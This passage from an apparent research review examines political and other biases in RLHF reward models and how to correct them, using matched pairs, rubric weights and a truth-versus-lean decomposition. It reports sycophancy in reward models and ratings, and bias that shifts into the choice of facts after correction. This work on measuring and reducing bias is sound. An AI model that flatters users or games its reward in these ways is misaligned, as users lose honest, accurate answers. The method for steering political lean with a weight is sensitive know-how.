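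Park and colleagues also consider raters who exaggerate their preferences to pull the result toward their own side. They propose having raters state how strongly they favor each answer, with a cost that makes honest reporting their best strategy. This could discourage partisan cheerleading, but it wouldn't correct labels from raters who sincerely believe a falsehood.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for a different problem, distress among raters, and has no results yet. Several of its tests check whether preferences change as raters work longer or see more disturbing material. Raters' politics rarely change during a shift, so those tests would probably miss a political lean. Another test may be more useful because it checks whether a pattern appears on the affected topics but not on neutral ones.

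### Matched pairs

Reward models can amplify a preference that is weak in the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. The two rewrites of each answer differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

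The reward models differed from the majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model rewarded features that people slightly disliked. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet on the jargon pairs, the reward models differed from people more than half the time. Part of the difference may come from the test, because people notice and reject a feature more easily when it is exaggerated.

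To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The difference between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the correction did not work for every feature:

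| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Before the correction, the models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, so penalizing sycophancy moved the models further from people's choices. A developer should therefore measure a bias before training against it.

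Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test political slant, but a developer could adapt their method to it by rewriting some rejected answers to say "death tax" and others to say "estate tax", keeping the facts the same. The developer would have to add left-leaning wording as often as right-leaning wording, because penalizing only one would create a lean toward the other.

Matched pairs work less well when a claim itself favors one side. No rewrite can make "the 2017 tax cuts paid for themselves" favor Democrats without changing what it asserts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that automatically finds possible biases in a reward model and builds similar training pairs. The system still has to filter out features that matter to an answer's quality, which is difficult when a political position is also a factual claim.

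Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or word fragments), but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, also fell, from 0.56 to 0.41. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers. The same training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which Ali and colleagues also used, did not show this loss. A model penalized for partisan wording might similarly begin to express the same lean through its choice of facts.

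### Separate weights for accuracy and politics

Written criteria let a developer change the reward for political argument without changing the reward for accuracy. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to derive 329 criteria from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Each criterion has a definition and a scoring scale. One measures how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments, and another measures the same for right-leaning arguments. A single scale from left to right would give the same score to an answer that argues both sides well and one that argues neither.

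The experiments used 89 of the criteria, mainly those on which the answers differed enough to be informative. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores on these criteria. The team tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B as base models. Each model scored a set of answers and ranked them by how well they followed the constitution. The team then estimated the weights that best predicted each model's rankings, so the starting weights came from AI judgments rather than human ones.

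To change the political lean, the team adjusted the reward as follows:

$$r' = r + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}})$$

The scores for right-leaning and left-leaning argument are $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original rewards. At $\lambda$ = 1, an answer that scores one point higher for right-leaning than for left-leaning argument gains half a standard deviation of reward. A negative $\lambda$ favors left-leaning argument.

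The training used 1,000 questions from 18 political topic groups. The shift to the right described earlier also appeared on the seven groups left out of training, which included guns and abortion. Varying $\lambda$ moved Gemma and Qwen to or past both ends of the range of political lean that the team found among existing models. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored lower than they had before training.

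This shows that a developer can control political lean with two weights. It doesn't show that doing so preserves truthfulness, because the team left mainly factual questions out of the political set and told the AI judge measuring political lean to ignore whether answers were correct.

### Can written criteria block biased labels?

Gaebler and colleagues tested two kinds of label bias, sycophancy and gender bias. They did not test whether written criteria can stop raters' party affiliation from affecting their judgments of truth.

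In the sycophancy test, models rated the same piece of writing once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The team could see this weight and replace it with a penalty. In all three models, a stronger penalty reduced the difference between the two ratings. The penalty also worked for written arguments, although the training examples were poems and math solutions.

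The team tested for gender bias using the altered job preferences described earlier. Ordinary reward models learned the bias from them, but rewards built from the criteria passed little of it on to the language models. One criterion measured whether a person's demographic details changed the answer, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly learn a preference for stereotypes.

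The comparison may somewhat favor the written criteria. The team fitted the criteria's weights to 200 altered pairs and unaltered rankings from the other experiments, while the ordinary reward models trained on 400 altered pairs alone. The unaltered rankings could have helped keep the weights stable.

Political bias would also be harder to block in this way, because the criteria do record which side an answer argues for. Labels from a left-leaning panel could raise the weight on left-leaning arguments. The developer would then have to notice and correct this, as the team did with sycophancy.

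Biased labels can also distort the weights on legitimate criteria. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) gives an example from university admissions. If women do more public service than men, labels biased against women can lead a model to undervalue public service. Similarly, labels from raters who distrust federal agencies could lead a reward model to undervalue official statistics. Gaebler and colleagues tried a partial safeguard that prevents desirable qualities from receiving negative weights. It would stop the reward model from penalizing accuracy, but accuracy could still receive too little weight.

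The accuracy score could also be biased. In these experiments, the model being trained graded its own answers, so if it scored a false claim that favors one side as accurate, a larger weight on accuracy would increase the reward for that mistake.

### When truth and political lean go together

The claim "Human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950" is true, and in American politics it also favors the left. If 90% of a panel prefers it to "Natural cycles have caused most of the warming since 1950," the labels can't show how much of that preference is due to the claim's truth and how much to its politics, and more labels on the same pair wouldn't help.

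A developer might try to remove everything in the reward that is correlated with political lean. Suppose a dataset has 50 climate claims that favor the left, 40 of them true, and 50 that favor the right, ten of them true. The reward is perfectly accurate, giving 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one. The average is 0.8 for claims that favor the left and 0.2 for claims that favor the right. Subtracting each side's average makes the two sides equal:

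| Claim | Original reward | Reward after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| True, favors the left | 1 | 0.2 |
| False, favors the left | 0 | −0.8 |
| True, favors the right | 1 | 0.8 |
| False, favors the right | 0 | −0.2 |

Before the subtraction, every true claim scored 1 higher than every false one. Afterward, a true left-leaning claim scored only 0.4 higher than a false right-leaning one, while a true right-leaning claim scored 1.6 higher than a false left-leaning one. The correction therefore introduced a political bias that the original reward did not have. If every left-leaning claim had been true and every right-leaning one false, the subtraction would have erased the difference in reward between true and false claims.

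This is an identification problem because different explanations fit the same data, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Isley and colleagues describe the same danger in admissions. If a developer removes all information related to gender, the method admits men and women in proportion to their share of applicants, even if one group is better qualified.

To separate truth from politics, a developer needs claims where the two come apart. "US carbon dioxide emissions have fallen since 2005" is true but suits opponents of new climate rules. "Climate change will make Florida uninhabitable by 2030" is false but suits their opponents. Once experts have established which claims are true, the developer can compare the reward gap when the truth favors the left, $G_L$, with the gap when it favors the right, $G_R$:

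$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{G_L + G_R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{political lean} = \frac{G_L - G_R}{2}$$

For the 80/20 panel in the worked example, the gaps on easier claims are 1.62 and 0.79, so accuracy contributes about 1.2 and political lean about 0.4. On hard claims, the gaps are 0.72 and −0.07, so accuracy contributes about 0.3 and lean again about 0.4. If the developer subtracts 0.4 from the left-leaning answer's lead in each comparison between the two sides, the true answer leads by the same amount whichever side it favors, and the false answer no longer wins on hard claims.

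The developer can make this correction without knowing who the raters were. It also works when one side's raters are more biased than the other's, which a balanced panel can't fix. However, the lean may vary by topic, so an estimate from climate claims might be wrong for immigration. The test claims for each side must also be equally difficult, or the estimated lean will include the difference in difficulty.

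A model's lean can also come from missing information instead of biased labels. When Isley and colleagues trained a model on real admissions scores, it rated the same application 0.67 points higher on average when the applicant appeared to be a woman. The bias almost disappeared when they added academic details missing from the model's summary of each application, apparently because the model had been using gender as a clue to those details. A reward model that can't check a climate claim might similarly use left-leaning language as a clue that the claim is true. Better evidence would address the cause, while subtracting the lean would leave the model still unable to check the claim.

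Ceron and colleagues list the relation between political stances and factuality as a question for future research. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias elsewhere, or removed something useful. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to tell. They recommend testing the answers a model writes after training with the corrected reward. For political bias, this would mean counting the false claims that favor each side before and after the correction.
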